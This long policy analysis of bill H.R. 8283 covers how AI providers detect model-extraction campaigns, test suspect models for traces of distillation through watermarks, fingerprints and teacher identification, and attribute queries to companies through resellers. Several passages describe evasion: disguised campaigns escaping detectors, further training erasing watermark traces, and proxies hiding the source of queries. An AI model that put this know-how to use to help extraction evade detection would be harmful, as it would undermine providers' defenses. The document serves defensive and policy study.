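Some campaigns divide their traffic between the provider's own API and the cloud platforms that resell the model, so the provider and the cloud company may each hold only part of the log. The bill's voluntary channel for reporting attacks to Commerce might not bring the parts together, because it is written for model owners, not cloud companies.

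### Research on detection

Early detectors analyzed each customer's queries separately. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measured the distance between each new query and the same customer's earlier ones, and raised an alarm when those distances stopped following a bell curve. Attackers at the time mostly copied image classifiers, often by querying them with slightly altered versions of earlier images, which produced unusual distances.

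PRADA does not carry over well to language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compared PRADA and several other detectors with the paper's own method. In one test, PRADA wrongly flagged 40.7% of normal traffic and caught only 10% of traffic that came entirely from attackers.

Their method examines a batch of traffic instead of a single customer. It converts the queries into embeddings and calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

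MMD² = S(new, new) + S(normal, normal) − 2 × S(new, normal)

S is the average similarity between a query from one group and a query from the other. If the new batch has the same mix of queries as normal traffic, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the new batch contains thousands of mathematics problems, its queries resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and the result rises. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold set using only normal traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks.

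Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post from an identity-verification company, gives the main result. Over 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the method caught all of the attack-only traffic and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the normal traffic. Mixed traffic is harder to detect. In the test where PRADA did badly, the method of Liu, Guo and Dong caught 99.3% of batches when a tenth of the queries were attacks, but only 28% when a twentieth were. An older statistic, the Mahalanobis distance, measures distance from the center of normal traffic relative to the usual spread. It caught 98.7% of batches when a twentieth of the queries were attacks, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of normal traffic.

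Real traffic changes from week to week, which harms detection more than any of these comparisons suggest. Khilar ran an MMD test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each internet address as an account and adding simulated campaigns of 50 accounts. Khilar set the test to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns.

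Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose interests shift in the same direction. Each week it summarizes the subjects each account asks about and compares them with the previous four weeks. It then tests whether the most closely matched group stands out more than comparable groups did in past weeks. Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of data, froze the design, and tested it on 17 later weeks. Three versions of it caught undisguised campaigns in 86–100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. The 50 campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. In the development weeks, detectors that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns.

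Ordinary people also act in groups, as when hundreds of students get the same homework. Khilar shows that this limits the share of campaigns any such monitor can catch. Suppose an innocent group whose queries are statistically identical to a campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. The monitor cannot tell the two apart, so it must flag the innocent group as often as it flags the campaign. If false alarms are allowed in at most a fraction α of weeks, the monitor can catch at most a fraction α/π of campaigns. For example, if false alarms are held to 1% of weeks and the innocent group appears in 10%, the monitor can catch at most a tenth of campaigns. Benchmark runs are the obvious candidates for such innocent activity. In the later weeks, Khilar's most robust detector raised an alarm every time an ordinary group ran the mathematics benchmark from ten accounts.

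The 50 campaign accounts also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts under observation in the experiments, at 14–50%. At a provider with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. The positive results therefore apply to a provider that has already narrowed its search, perhaps to accounts that share a cloud region or payment type.

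Disguise helps a campaign escape detection, but it makes the answers collected less useful for training. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did. That result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, and it does not apply to a company that can forward its own customers' requests.

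When Khilar's main early detector raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. In a November follow-up, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tries to find the rest from when requests start and finish, without using their content.

Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 keys, and each copy waits for one answer before it sends the next request. Any single key is busy at some moments and idle at others, yet the number of busy keys stays close to eight. Forty unrelated customers would produce a total that rises and falls much more. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

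R = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for each key

Unrelated customers have an R of about 1. If keys take turns, R falls below 1, because a rise on one key offsets a fall on another. In the example, each key is busy about a fifth of the time, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. The total hardly varies, so R is close to zero.

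Khilar gave the method a fifth of a campaign's accounts and had it rank all the others by how closely their timing matched. For several common ways of sharing keys, within 20 minutes it ranked a random campaign account above a random outside account 92–100% of the time. The tests included real traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 accounts. At 92%, about 240 of 3,000 outside accounts would still, on average, rank above a given campaign account. A search of that traffic without any starting accounts failed to find the shared-key campaigns Khilar had planted.

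Khilar points out that a legitimate company that spreads one job over several keys produces exactly the same timing as an extraction campaign. If a content detector wrongly flags one of an insurer's keys, for example, the timing method will find the others, and the false alarm could spread to them.

Other defenses give suspicious users misleading answers instead of blocking them. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) uses a score that builds up over a session, based partly on query length and on words such as "define" and "explain". In a test on 500 simulated sessions of 50 innocent medical questions each, the defense was wrongly triggered in 1.3% of sessions at one threshold and in none at a stricter one. The most demanding simulation of a student preparing for an exam came close to the stricter threshold. Even if real users behave like the simulated ones, zero false alarms in 500 sessions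 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

### False alarms among millions of accounts

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) that separating unauthorized distillation from legitimate requests will be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Part of the difficulty is that when nearly all users are innocent, even a very small error rate will wrongly flag many of them.

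In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure, the number of "reasoning tokens" that distillers extract. The measure leaves out the model's final answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about.

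Final answers and summaries are still worth collecting. 许's Chinese news report on the announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes a test in which Anthropic trained a student model on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. The student solved 80.4% of problems on a programming benchmark after training on full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries. Part of both scores may reflect what the student could already do, but a distiller may lose little by never trying to obtain hidden reasoning, and a classifier built to catch such attempts would have nothing to detect.

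The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so legitimate customers pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

Because the classifier blocks individual requests, the rate is probably a share of requests, not accounts. If a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand innocent requests at random, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one block, and the insurer with two million claims should expect about 2,000 blocks. Khilar's 2% is the share of weeks in which the monitor raises any false alarm, and Dai and Dong count sessions. None of these figures measures the chance that a provider will accuse an innocent customer.

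A hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which are used for extraction. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 4,950 extracting accounts and 9,995 legitimate ones. Only about a third of the flagged accounts are extracting, although the detector classifies more than 99.8% of all accounts correctly.

The provider then checks the flagged accounts for a second signal, such as a payment card used on many other accounts. This signal is present in 90% of extracting accounts and 1% of innocent ones. If the two signals are independent, about 98% of the accounts with both are extracting.

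| Accounts | Extracting | Innocent | Share extracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the first signal | 4,950 | 9,995 | 33% |
| Flagged by both, if independent | 4,455 | 100 | 98% |
| Flagged by both, if half the false alarms repeat | 4,455 | 4,998 | 47% |
| Flagged by both, if all the false alarms repeat | 4,455 | 9,995 | 31% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. Each signal multiplies the odds that an account is extracting by the signal's catch rate divided by its false positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 1,999. The first signal multiplies them by 990, to about 1 to 2, and the second multiplies them by 90, to about 45 to 1. The second signal is much less accurate than the first, but it changes the result more visibly because the first has already removed nearly all the innocent accounts. Requiring both signals also means the provider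 misses 545 extracting accounts instead of 50.

The chance that a flagged account is extracting depends as much on how common extraction is as on the detectors, and no provider knows exactly how common it is. If only 500 accounts were extracting, fewer than 5% of the accounts flagged by the first signal would be extracting, compared with about 82% of those flagged by both signals.

Independence means that an innocent account flagged by the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent account to trigger the second. The bill's factors are often not independent. A benchmark run has a high volume, a repeated template and a narrow subject, so one innocent activity may trigger all three signals. If half of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second, the share of accusations that are correct falls from 98% to 47%. If all of them do, it falls to 31%. That is worse than using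 the first signal alone, because the second clears none of the innocent customers flagged by the first and misses some of the guilty ones.

Evidence about an account's identity is usually more independent of evidence about the content of its prompts. An insurer that sends repetitive prompts will normally pay with its own card and give its real address, so a false identity would strengthen the case against an account. The Beijing benchmarking team is an exception. It has to hide its location to reach the model, and if it buys access from a reseller, its account may share a payment card with hundreds of others. Both signals would flag it even though it trained no model.

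A provider can measure the overlap directly by sampling accounts that the first detector flagged and investigators later cleared, and counting how many trigger the second signal. Testing the second signal on ordinary customers would give the 1% rate in the example, which is the wrong figure for accounts that already look unusual.

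## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Query logs record nothing that happens after the answers leave the provider's servers. To find out whether a developer trained on those answers, an investigator has to examine the suspect model. Researchers have developed five main kinds of test, which need different amounts of access.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs |
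|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who made it | Text answers | Nothing |
| Comparing style | Text answers | Text from each possible teacher |
| Picking the likely teacher | Token probabilities, usually from downloaded weights | Text from each possible teacher and an earlier version of the suspect |
| Looking for a watermark's trace | Text answers, though weights help | The teacher's secret key, in use when it wrote the answers |
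| Looking for a planted fingerprint | Text answers, though weights help | The same, plus answers altered for the purpose |

Access is easy when a lab publishes its weights, as many Chinese labs do. A closed suspect returns text, but often no token probabilities.

### Models that give another company's name

A developer who trains a model on another model's answers may forget to remove sentences such as "I am Claude". The new model can then give the wrong name when someone asks what it is. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for this. Software repeatedly rewrote 50 initial prompts until they got past each model's training about its own identity. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, all Chinese, gave the highest number of suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

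One measure counted only answers in which a model claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max each did so in 25% of attempts. But the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant, did so in 29%. A base model has no fixed name and continues text in ways common in its training data, which probably included many web pages quoting ChatGPT.

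The signal is also easy to remove. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B claimed another identity in 21% of attempts, but the version trained to follow instructions never did. A wrong name is a reason to investigate further, but a developer may have trained on another model's outputs even if its own model identifies itself correctly.

### Style, grammar and shared mistakes

Lee and colleagues also had a model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, but Phi-4, from OpenAI's business partner Microsoft, scored 4.05. Even if the resemblance came from training on GPT-4o's answers, the score could not show whether OpenAI had permitted that training.

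Resemblance is also a poor guide to which model was the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small and old model, on answers from five larger models, then tried to match each student with its teacher. Measures of overall similarity did barely better than guessing.

Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labeled each word by its part of speech and recorded common sequences of four, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. A simple classifier that used these sequences picked the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the classifier had to choose one of the five teachers even if none was right.

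Shared mistakes could be stronger evidence than shared correct answers. Two good models will both output 144 for 12 × 12, whether or not one was trained on the other's outputs, but they are unlikely to independently generate the same nonexistent court case. The tester would still have to check that the mistake did not come from a web page both models were trained on.

A model's unusual writing habits can also help show whether another model was trained on its outputs. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use special typographic characters unusually often. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a suspect model predicts o1's text when plain codes replace those characters. The gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models trained on o1's answers. It was 0.037 for a Google model that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, so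 a gap suggests training on o1's outputs but does not prove it.

### Picking the teacher from a list

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. A student model (one trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher) often gives the highest probability to answers from a model that isn't its teacher, because some models write plain, predictable text that every model predicts well. In one set of experiments by Rawat and colleagues, comparing raw probabilities never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

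Their own method compares the suspect with an earlier version of the same model, called the reference:

score = reference's average loss − suspect's average loss

The loss is L from the pens example divided by the number of tokens, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.6 on text from teacher A and 0.9 on text from teacher B, while the reference's losses are 0.7 and 1.4. The suspect improves on the reference by 0.5 on B's text but only 0.1 on A's, which points to B even though the suspect's own loss is lower on A's text.

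The researchers trained 24 small student models on answers from three teacher models and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have been trained on R1's answers.

Deciding whether *any* candidate is the teacher is harder. The method selects the top candidate only if it beats the next one by more than a threshold on two sets of prompts. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the test identified the teacher of 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test correctly selected none of the remaining candidates. When they instead set the threshold using students of *different* teachers, the test wrongly selected a substitute for the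 missing teacher in five of 19 cases. An investigator with a new closed model and no known students of it would have to set the threshold this second way.

Even zero errors in 19 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. All 19 students had learned from some teacher, so these trials do not measure how often a model with no teacher would test positive.

The method depends heavily on reasoning text. Given only R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as the teacher. Outsiders therefore can't rely on it for a closed model that hides its reasoning. The model's owner could run the test on its own records of the hidden text, but the test might miss a student trained only on summaries of that text.

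The method's rankings can be misleading. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI copied them. But the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was the far older GPT-2 XL, and o1 scores lower because its reasoning is hidden. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call their findings on such models preliminary.

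Another way to set a threshold is to train new models with a known history. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured which group a suspect model resembled. With a small Llama model as the suspect, the test identified every distilled copy at a significance level of 2%. Repeating this for a leading lab's model would require the lab's starting model and data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, estimates that experiments at that scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

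### Watermarks that leave a trace

A provider can make later tests easier by marking its answers. When two words would fit equally well, software normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but software with the key can check whether a long passage contains the expected choices.

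A student that trains on enough marked text acquires a slight preference for the same choices. Sander and colleagues reported this in 2024 in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, and tested for it by counting the preferred tokens in a suspect's answers. At Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test:

1. Ask the suspect 1,900 mathematics questions.
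2. Calculate how training on its answers would change the weights of a small, unrelated model.
3. Make the same calculation for text that the teacher writes under its real key and under each of 999 decoy keys.
4. Remove the changes that any mathematics text would cause, then rank the 1,000 keys by how closely the remaining changes match the suspect's.

The result is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as closely) ÷ 1,000

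If the real key ranks first, p is 0.001. A model that had never trained on the marked text would produce that result about once in 1,000 tests.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models from 24 starting models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of text and 45% when it depended on the longest. The 2024 test caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. At the harder setting in a smaller trial, Meta's test caught 78% of 50 students trained on SynthID-marked text.

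These were favorable conditions, because all the training answers carried the mark. When only a tenth carried it, the test did no better than chance. The tester also has to know what the student copied. In one trial, at a 1% false positive rate, mathematics prompts identified all the students and programming prompts identified 5% of them.

The mark was still detectable after a student model was slightly compressed or trained further by trial and error, but not after further training on unmarked reasoning examples. In one trial, training on those examples cut the detection rate to 1%, the same as the false positive rate, while the students' mathematics scores rose. A copier could therefore hide the mark through ordinary training that also improves the model.

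Claude's watermark has further limits as evidence of extraction. It is sparse in code, where changing a word may break the program, and several campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted programming. It also does not identify the customer, so answers sold to a licensed partner carry the same kind of mark as answers sent to a false account. Anthropic announced the watermark only in August 2026, so it almost certainly cannot help with the July accusation about Kimi K3.

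Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists nearly all current Claude models as watermarked, including those accessed through cloud providers. Regulators and law enforcement agencies can ask to use the detector. But the detector only checks whether Claude processed a piece of text, so a student model's own answers need a separate test, such as Meta's.

### Fingerprints planted for later proof

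Claude's watermark exists to label AI text under European law, and any trace it leaves in a student model is a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark designed to pass into student models.

Their key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each point in the text. A standard watermark of this type makes all the green tokens somewhat more likely. The fingerprint instead uses a small stand-in for the unknown student, and adjusts the teacher's preference for each token in proportion to

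Δ = q × (g − G)

Here q is the stand-in's probability for the token, g is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and G is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the next word could be "large" (red, 0.5), "big" (green, 0.4) or "vast" (green, 0.1). G is 0.5, so the adjustments are −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05. A standard watermark would favor "big" and "vast" equally, but the fingerprint favors "big" more because a student is more likely to learn to use it.

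To test a suspect, an investigator gives it n short passages to continue and records the share of green tokens among its next words. If half the vocabulary is green, an unrelated model should score about 0.5. The chance that it would score as high as an observed share s is at most

p = exp(−2n(s − 0.5)²)

A small bias is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. A share of 0.55 gives a p-value of about 0.007 over 1,000 passages and about 0.00005 over 2,000.

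In a trial with school mathematics problems, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01, while a standard watermark that lowered the teacher's accuracy equally gave 0.09. A stronger mark lowers accuracy further, so the owner has to give customers slightly worse answers to get better evidence. If investigators test many models, a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence, because about two out of 200 unrelated models would reach it by chance.

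A test with a secret key is valid only if the owner fixed the key beforehand. An owner who tried 1,000 keys on a rival's model and reported the best match would often find a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance. Since the owner is also the accuser, Commerce could ask the owner to deposit the key with a third party and have an independent laboratory run the test.

### Inheriting traces without sending a query

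A developer's model can pick up traces of a closed model that the developer has never used, most simply through web pages where people have posted a chatbot's answers. This may explain why a base model calls itself by the wrong name, but it is less likely to explain a watermark's trace. Meta's test detected no trace when a tenth of the training examples were watermarked, and one provider's watermarked answers would normally make up a much smaller share of a general web collection.

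Public datasets are a more serious problem, because a developer may train on them intensively without knowing where all the text came from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used software to trace the origins of four openly documented models through papers, code and dataset descriptions. It found 1,060 verified links to other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The models' developers had not known about some of these links.

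The main paper on DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that OpenAI models generated its training data. But some of the data came from another of the institute's tools, which uses Claude by default. A test that found traces of Claude in DR Tulu could therefore be correct, even though a reader of the main paper would think it was wrong. Adhikesaven and colleagues could trace only documented links, so the real number of links is probably higher.

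A model can also inherit traces of another model's outputs from the open model it was built on. Semafor reports that the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaigns suggests, Composer 2 could test positive even if Cursor never trained on those outputs itself. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin, which makes this inheritance hard to trace.

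CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has extracted an American model's capabilities, others can freely distill them from that developer's model. Just Security cites a similar analysis by a Taiwanese research institute, which finds that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese labs reach others through open-weight releases and published designs. Open-weight releases could carry a teacher's traces, but published designs would leave no watermark because they spread ideas about how to build a model, not the American model's outputs.

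Skills could plausibly spread through open models, but nobody has measured how much they do. CNAS acknowledges that differences between American and Chinese models' test scores cannot settle the matter. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had distilled those skills. But the same pattern would appear if their developers had put more effort into commercially useful subjects.

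If the claim is right, a positive test is weaker evidence against any particular lab. Suppose three labs query an American model directly, and ten others train only on those labs' open models. A test that flags 80% of the first group and 50% of the second will flag about seven labs on average, and only about a third of them will have queried the American model.

Tests can also miss real extraction. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that using one model to filter data or judge answers for training another leaves little or no trace in the second model's weights. Tests might therefore miss DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to grade answers. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that some develop ways to hide evidence of copying.

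### What a positive result proves under the bill

Even a convincing test showing that a foreign lab's model learned from Claude's answers would not be enough for officials to establish a model extraction attack. The model's weights don't record which account sent the questions, whether its owner gave a false name, or what Anthropic's terms prohibited at the time.

In the earlier examples, the Korean company that had a license and the Shenzhen lab that only downloaded a public file of answers would both test positive. Even a perfect test could not distinguish either of them from the Hangzhou lab that used 500 false accounts.

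A positive result also does not show how much the student model gained from the teacher's outputs. Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher of a student trained on only 32 answers, far too few to pass on much skill. A Just Security article notes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work, and expresses hope that the bill's assessment will fill that gap. To do so, the assessment would need evidence beyond these tests, which can show only that some training took place.

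A negative result does not prove a suspect innocent either. The lab may have removed the mark through training, or the investigator may have asked the model about the wrong subject. Under the better reading of the bill, an attack can also be complete before any training begins.

### Combining logs with model tests

If officials had only the logs, the Hangzhou lab could say it was benchmarking the American model, and if they had only a positive test, it could say its model had learned from a public dataset. Having both kinds of evidence makes each explanation less likely, especially if the lab's model shows traces of the American model in the same subjects the accounts asked about and was trained after the queries.

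The logs can also make the model test more accurate. They show which subjects to test and contain the exact answers the suspected accounts received. In Meta's trial, further training cut the detection rate of a text-only test to 1%, but a test that used the student's weights and the exact answers it had trained on still detected 82% at the same false positive rate.

Exact answers could also help with indirect inheritance. A provider could have its model answer the logged questions again and keep the new answers private. If the suspect model predicted the delivered answers clearly better than the private ones, it probably trained on the delivered answers or a copy of them. A model that learned only from another lab's open model should predict both sets about equally well. Xu and colleagues caution that most methods for recognizing individual texts from a model's early, large-scale training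 barely beat chance. The comparison would therefore need thousands of answers, as well as trials on large models, before officials could rely on it.

A provider could give a suspicious group of accounts its own watermark key. If a lab's model later showed the watermark from that key, it would link the model to the group's answers and not just to Claude in general. A separate key for each of the 500 accounts would probably fail, because each would mark only about 0.2% of the answers. A shared key could work if the group supplied most of the training data, but to get the evidence, the provider would have to let the extraction continue.

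Even that match would show only where the answers came from and where they ended up. If SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic alleges, logs could identify the accounts that produced them, and a test of SenseTime's model could show that it was trained on them. Officials would still need payment records, messages or witnesses to show whether SenseTime ordered the queries or only bought answers someone else had already collected.

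## Tying the activity to a named company

H.R. 8283 would require officials to settle questions like the one about SenseTime, because its assessment must determine which particular entities carried out attacks.

To tie logged queries to a named company, officials have to identify which accounts belong together, find out who operated them, and show which company received the answers. Under the bill, they also consider whether a government helped that company.

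| Link | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a group of accounts | Shared prompts, payment cards, addresses and timing | The provider and any cloud company hosting the model | One honest business with several keys; a reseller's unrelated customers |
| Accounts to an operator | Registration details, login addresses, rented servers, staff identities | The provider; payment, hosting and phone companies | Stolen identities; a shared proxy; an employee acting alone |
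| Operator to the company that received the answers | Invoices, file transfers, messages, timing against a model release, traces in the model | The companies themselves; intelligence agencies | Benchmarking; purchase of an existing dataset; inherited traces |
| Company to a state body | Orders, contracts, funding, intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies; the company; the government concerned | Ordinary subsidies; officials who knew but did not help |

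Each step in linking the accounts to a company adds doubt. Suppose officials are 95% sure that the 500 accounts form one group, 90% sure that a certain contractor ran them if they do, and 80% sure that the contractor was working for the Hangzhou lab if it ran them. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%, even though no single step looked weak. An intercepted message in which a manager at the lab orders the queries would help more than a small improvement to any of these figures, because it would connect the lab to the accounts directly.

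The American provider holds most of the evidence for the first link and very little for the last two. A lawsuit could in principle force an accused company to hand over records. But a Chinese intellectual property specialist, quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), said American companies had chosen lobbying over litigation because neither country's law offered them a clear route. The US government can subpoena American payment and cloud companies, and its intelligence agencies may be able to collect evidence inside China.

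### From accounts to an operator

If all 500 accounts log in from one office network in Hangzhou, whoever runs that network probably runs the accounts. Providers cannot count on this, because a customer can send requests through a VPN or a rented server whose address thousands of people share. Networks of compromised smart devices hide the source better. Lawfare describes an April 2026 advisory in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in other countries warned of a "major shift" by Chinese hackers toward such networks. If a lab used this method, its queries would appear in the query log to come from household cameras and routers around the world.

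Payments are often more revealing, because a card or bank account normally has a verified holder. But the holder may be a victim of card theft or someone paid to open accounts, so investigators look for the source of the money. This may require records from several companies in several countries.

Staff identities can connect accounts to a company more directly. OpenAI relied on them in its February memo to Congress, which accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs for distillation. The memo also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. An engineer who signs up with a work email address might only be working on a personal project. But if ten engineers run the same collection program on company servers, and the company pays the bills, it is hard to believe the company was not involved.

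Investigators also have to allow for deliberate misdirection, since anyone can type a rival's name into a registration form. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as months of payments from a company's bank account, therefore deserves more weight than a name or an email address.

### How resellers break the chain

Anthropic does not serve customers in mainland China, but people there can buy access to Claude from resellers known as "transfer stations". As *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* explains, these businesses buy API access outside China and redistribute it to users inside. A typical arrangement works like this:

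1. The reseller opens or acquires many accounts outside China.
2. It gives each customer a key to its own server.
3. The customer's program sends a prompt to that server, which forwards it to the model through one of the pooled accounts.
4. The model's answer returns by the same route.

The provider's log shows the reseller's account and address. Only the reseller knows which customer sent the prompt, and it may keep no record or a false one.

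Proxies serve far more customers than just a few AI labs. Zilan Qian writes in ChinaTalk that Chinese developers can buy access to Claude on a public market across GitHub, Taobao and Telegram for as little as 10% of the official price. Qian argues that Anthropic's February report and other accounts misread this market by treating proxies as something that selected labs designed to extract models.

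This affects how much activity a company is accused of, as well as which company is accused. Suppose a reseller's 2,000 accounts handle 10 million exchanges a month, and a lab is responsible for 300,000 of those exchanges. An investigator could correctly group the accounts and identify the lab as a customer, but still blame it for all 10 million exchanges, more than 30 times the true number.

Resellers can also collect training data themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that resellers keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and by saving customers' prompts and answers for resale. A lab that buys those records may not have requested any of the queries. The customers wanted help with their work, and the reseller may have been the only party that planned to use the answers for training.

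Some resellers do not deliver the model they advertise. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test by CISPA, a German research center, of proxy access to "Gemini-2.5". The model behind the proxy scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. A lab's receipt for a million Gemini answers therefore does not prove that they came from Gemini. The lab might still have *attempted* an attack, but officials could not count those answers as extracted capabilities.

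Investigators can identify some of a reseller's accounts by becoming its customer. They buy an API key, send a prompt containing a sentence that nobody else would write, and ask the model provider to search its logs for that sentence. Repeating this many times reveals more of the accounts. To learn who the other customers are, investigators still need the reseller's records, an informant, or prompts that only one lab would plausibly send.

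### "Fraudulent account network providers"

The bill has a separate category, the fraudulent account network provider, for those who supply accounts. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines it as a foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" creates, obtains, maintains, sells or brokers accounts, or otherwise provides access to them. The accounts must give entities of concern access to closed-source models that the owner's location restrictions would otherwise block them from using. Nearly everyone in China is an entity of concern, so a transfer station that sells access to Claude there would normally qualify if it has the required knowledge, even if its customers extract nothing.

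It is less clear what a reseller must know. The better reading is that it must know not only that it is selling accounts but also that its customers are in a restricted place. If knowing about the sale were enough, the word "knowingly" would protect almost nobody, since anyone who sells an account knows they are doing so. A Chinese-language shop page that promises Claude "without a VPN" would be good evidence that the reseller knew where its customers were, as would instructions for answering Anthropic's identity checks.

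A software company in Kuala Lumpur that sells API access to any business with a credit card may not know where its customers are. It would find it harder to claim ignorance if Anthropic sent it a list of its Chinese customers and it kept serving them. Choosing not to find out might not protect it either, because American courts often treat willful blindness as knowledge, but mere carelessness should not count as knowledge.

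The definition also covers only a "foreign entity", while the bill's definition of an entity of concern covers a "foreign person or entity". A student who sells a few accounts on Telegram could argue that an individual is not an entity. Congress could settle this by using the same words in both places.

The bill has an exception for entities, such as VPN services, that create or transmit location information to help people in countries of concern use the internet for "purposes of freedom of expression". A VPN company does not need to check what each user does. But the exception applies only "on the basis of this activity alone", so a VPN company that also sold Claude accounts would not be protected for those sales.

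People in China often need more than a VPN to open an account. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* also mentions foreign phone numbers and international payment methods. A service that rents out phone numbers could argue that a Japanese number is a kind of location information. It would be harder for a service that rents out payment cards to make that argument, even if its customers were journalists. Both could still reply that the definition requires providing access to an account, which they never did.

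Using a reseller does not protect a lab. A lab that collects training data by sending prompts through a transfer station has probably used unauthorized credentials and carried out the attack itself, and the reseller may be a fraudulent account network provider. Officials could name the reseller without identifying the lab. Evidence that someone sold accounts in China would not be enough for them to name the lab.

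### Companies outside China

A company incorporated outside a country of concern can still be an entity of concern. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so it qualifies, and so would its subsidiary in Singapore or Germany. A lab that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its researchers in Beijing would probably still qualify, because the bill also covers entities "located" in a country of concern.

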